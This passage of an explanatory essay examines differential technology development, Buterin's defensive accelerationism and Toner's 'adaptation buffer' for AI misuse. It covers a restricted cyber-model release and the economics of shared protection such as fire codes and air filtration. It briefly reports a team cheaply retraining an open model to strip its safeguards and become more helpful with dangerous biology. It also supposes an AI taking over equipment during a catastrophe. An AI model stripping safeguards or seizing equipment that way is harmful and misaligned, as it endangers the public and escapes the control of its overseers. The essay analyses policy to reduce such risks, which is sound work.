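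Bostrom's clearest example of a technology to delay is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Any process that produces fissile material with less energy or in a smaller plant weakens the barrier that has kept nuclear weapons out of private hands. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that. He also advises caution about speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines. The technologies he would speed up include better ways to monitor disease outbreaks and detect secret weapons programmes.

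In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues brought the principle closer to a method. They start from a specific risk and look for technologies that would reduce it. A safety technology makes the dangerous technology itself less risky, as a lock on a gun does. A defensive technology protects people without changing the dangerous technology, as a bulletproof vest does. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as wind turbines do when they replace coal plants. Substitutes have an advantage over bans because they also weaken the commercial reason for developing the risky technology.

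Sandbrink et al. modelled the approach on climate policy, which has tried to make low-emission technologies arrive sooner. The published version of their paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the approach. It works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink et al. find that both are sometimes possible, and regard the approach as one consideration among several in governing technology.

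Foresight is the harder condition to meet. Deutsch argues that nobody can predict discoveries, and Bostrom concedes that the principle does not fit his own urn metaphor, in which the colour of each ball comes as a complete surprise. He suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. But some defences need little foresight. Clean air and a stockpile of masks would help against an airborne germ that no one had foreseen, so it makes sense to start with such defences when predictions are poor.

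### Defence without a central authority

Bostrom's principle does not specify who should control the protective technologies. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, addressed this in "My techno-optimism", a late 2023 essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin's position is known as defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. Buterin (2025) restates it in *d/acc*, arguing that people should speed up technology but favour tools that make defence easier without giving central authorities more power.

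He thinks these two aims support each other. Free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, and he gives Switzerland as an example. Where attack is easy, he expects either constant danger or a protector who takes power and keeps it. He therefore rejects Bostrom's imagined system of "freedom tags", adding that central authorities are often a source of risk themselves. His example is Covid, which government-funded research may have caused and which the World Health Organization took years to describe as airborne. The origin of the virus remains unresolved, so only the point about the WHO's delay is secure.

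Buterin illustrates his hopes with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears that, twenty years earlier, would have been five times as bad as Covid. Most buildings already filter their air, and within a day pocket devices can detect the virus. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The epidemic dies out in two months, before most people have done anything more drastic.

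The story is plausible only if the precautions work well. Suppose each infected person would infect five others on average without protection, and filtered air reduces that to two. If 60 per cent of people then take precautions that stop all the infections they would have caused, the average falls to 0.8 new infections per case and the epidemic shrinks. If the precautions stop only half of those infections, the average is 1.4 and the epidemic grows. A voluntary defence therefore requires both effective equipment and willing people, and somebody has to install the filters years in advance.

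The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who worry about AI. They told him that if highly capable AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these defences, and governments must also slow the dangerous work. He replied that he prefers legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe, since this would give them a reason to secure it. If liability were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

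One way to do this would be to build industrial AI hardware that stops working unless three international bodies all approve it every week. Laptops would be exempt. Each approval would cover every device at once, so no one could use it to favour a friend or punish a rival. This would still be a central switch, and its safety would depend on the people who controlled it. Buterin's approach can reduce the need for central authority, but he does not think it can always eliminate it.

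### The time before a capability becomes cheap

The objection about time is especially strong for AI because its capabilities spread so fast. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As computing becomes cheaper and more efficient, more people can afford a given level of performance, and the richest developers can afford a higher one. A new capability therefore tends to appear first in a few expensive systems, and by the time it is common, the richest developers have something better. GPT-3, for example, was huge and very expensive when OpenAI released it in 2020. Nielsen points out that four years later many openly available models were far better, and some had cost relatively little to train.

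Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The essay was a reply to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that contain a trained model, and building safeguards into the models themselves. Toner agrees that even a single attack could be catastrophic, but she thinks trying to restrict access indefinitely would fail.

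Toner's argument depends on the difference between the most advanced AI and AI that has reached a fixed level of ability. A government that wants to know who leads the field can watch a few enormous computing centres. A model that can help a novice attack a power grid stays just as dangerous after better models appear, and each year more people can afford it. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

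An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspection agency and even military confrontation, even though uranium is a physical bottleneck. Chips are a physical bottleneck for AI, but the number needed for a given task keeps falling. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good laptop a couple of years later.

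The buffer usually ends before an attacker could afford to train a dangerous model himself, because someone else can release one first. Safeguards offer little protection once a model is released. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model and made it far more helpful with dangerous biology.

Recent estimates suggest that defenders have only months before open models match the leading closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were about four months behind. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Two models are a small sample, and one unexpected release could leave defenders less time.

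Few defences can reach the people who need them in that time. A company that runs software for millions of customers can update it within days, but healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw. Recent pandemic vaccines took six months to a year, and new air systems for a country's buildings would take many years. If defenders wait until a capability appears, most will still be unprepared when it becomes freely available.

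Toner proposes two ways to give defenders more time. Developers can hold back open versions of the riskiest systems for a while, and experts can get better at forecasting new capabilities. If open models gain a capability four months after it first appears, defenders who see it coming a year ahead have sixteen months to prepare. Delaying the open release by a further year would also give them sixteen months, but only if every developer with a comparable model agreed to wait.

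Toner suggests that governments use that time to train the operators of power and water systems, plan for recovery after a large cyberattack, screen orders for sensitive biological materials and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these ideas as a sketch, since she is an expert in neither field. When she wrote, she thought AI companies' tests had already given enough warning that models would soon help novices make known pathogens. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that summer found no clear benefit from such models, so the warning may have come early. Even if it did, preparing early does little harm, because defences such as masks and recovery plans are useful anyway.

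Toner does not claim her strategy is sure to succeed. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, or a new technique might suddenly make already-public models much better at hacking. The UK institute found that models attack networks more successfully when they use more computing power, which supports the second worry, because an attacker can improve an open model to some extent just by spending more on running it.

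### A restricted release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company can give some users a new capability before others. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules (*Path to Astra*). Only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version, which began to appear two days later, refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and relax the restrictions later through a programme called Daybreak.

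Astra later succeeded against the UK institute's hardest simulated network, which supported the company's caution. If open models are four to seven months behind, one with similar skills could appear between January and April 2027, which fits Haigh's forecast that open models would reach that level during 2027. The chosen testers would then have had a head start of well under a year.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) observes that limits on who can use AI impede beneficial uses along with harmful ones, and become less practical as more developers catch up. Astra refuses a small hospital's security team just as it refuses a criminal. If the testers mainly protect large technology companies, the organisations slowest to patch will gain little from the delay unless they rent their software from one of those companies.

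Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation, by which they mean reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread to a given extent. A restricted release gives people time to adapt, but its benefit depends on whether they use that time to fix flaws in systems that other people rely on.

### Securing buildings instead of matches

Fire is a good example of a danger that societies have adapted to on a large scale. They protect the surroundings with building codes, alarms and fire crews, rather than trying to make matches that can light candles but not curtains. Nielsen thinks societies will have to deal with biological threats and powerful AI in the same way, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a single machine, but protections in the surroundings work no matter who is using it.

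Fire protection is expensive. *Total Cost of Fire in the United States* (Zhuang, Payyappalli and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost of fire at $328.5bn in 2014, or 1.9 per cent of GDP. Of this, $273.1bn was spent on protection and $55.4bn was losses, which Nielsen's figure of more than $300bn for fire safety includes. The report covers only buildings, not wildfires or vehicle fires, according to the University at Buffalo's *The total cost of structural fires in the United States is…* (2017).

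Americans therefore spent about five dollars on protection for every dollar they lost. That may not have been too much, because the losses would have been far larger without the protection. The spending was almost nine times the $31bn a year that the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimate the whole world needs to prepare for pandemics. A rich society can afford to spend heavily on a shared defence once people accept it as a normal cost of building.

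Nielsen suggests, with a half-joking comparison, that buildings could keep out germs too. He credits Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risk, with noticing that high-containment laboratory space costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco, with both very roughly $1,000 a square foot. Nielsen suggests that people might have both the means and the motive to protect every building if biological disasters became frequent enough.

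At that price, 500 square feet for each of about 340 million Americans would cost $170tn, more than five times the country's annual output. But ordinary buildings would not need to meet a laboratory's standard, because a laboratory must stop nearly every escape, while a defence against an epidemic only has to keep it from growing. Ventilation and filters far short of that standard could help a good deal, at a much lower price.

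### Who pays for shared safety

Companies provide some kinds of safety without prompting. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly fifty in fifty years, and Nielsen thinks this is partly because a crash is immediate, visible and ruinous for business. He finds that markets do much worse when the harm is slow to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on people who were not part of the sale, as with pollution.

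Protection against epidemics has the second of these problems. Suppose that filtering an office's air costs the employer $100 a year for each worker. The filter saves the employer $60 in sick leave, and saves $300 for other people whom the workers would have infected. The employer would lose $40 by installing it, although society as a whole would gain $260. Most employers would therefore not install the filter, and the building would be unprotected if an attacker released a disease.

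Markets have both succeeded and failed at making refrigerators safe. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were much safer for owners but damaged the ozone layer, as scientists discovered decades later. Governments then agreed to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Nielsen notes that DuPont, the largest CFC maker, came to support the phase-out after spending more than a decade looking for replacements it could sell. In Sandbrink's terms, a substitute had made it easier to restrict the dangerous technology.

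Governments can require protection, as they do with fire codes, or tax the danger. To set a tax, they have to estimate the harm, which is difficult even for measurable pollution. Official American estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide have ranged from less than $10 under President Trump to more than $200 under President Biden. Estimating the harm from a weapon that nobody has invented would be harder still. Under Buterin's proposal to hold equipment owners liable, nobody has to estimate the harm in advance, but an owner who cannot pay for a catastrophe has less reason to prevent one. Building standards are cruder than taxes or liability, but to set them governments need only judge that the protection is worth its price.

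### When defence is dangerous or impossible

Some protective tools would also be useful to attackers. Thieves can use the same software that helps owners find and fix flaws. Hannu Rajaniemi, the chief executive of the biotechnology company Red Queen Bio, has suggested wearable devices that would detect a biological threat and immediately adjust the wearer's immune system. A hacker who took control of such devices could harm the wearers. Nielsen has a different worry, that safety work on AI makes the systems more attractive to customers and so speeds up the whole technology, including the dangerous discoveries it may lead to.

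Attackers can do little with masks, air filters and spare transformers, so a society that cannot tell whether a sophisticated defence would help attackers more than defenders can begin with these. But they are less glamorous than new inventions, and someone has to keep paying for them through years when they are not needed.

Bostrom accepts that differential technological development is not enough on its own if a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attack keeps the advantage even after both technologies have matured. Nielsen calls a cheap weapon of this kind a "dominant" recipe for ruin. His extreme example is an easy way to create a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He finds it more plausible that someone could make tiny machines that copy themselves faster than anyone could stop them, though nobody has shown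 that this is possible either.

If a weapon brought a 5 per cent risk of devastation every year and no defence ever arrived, devastation would be more than 99 per cent likely within a century. Delaying the weapon by ten years would only postpone the same risk, although many people would live more of their lives before it began. The remaining options would be to prevent the weapon's discovery or to stop everyone willing to use it from getting the means, possibly through the kind of surveillance that Buterin hopes good defences will make unnecessary.
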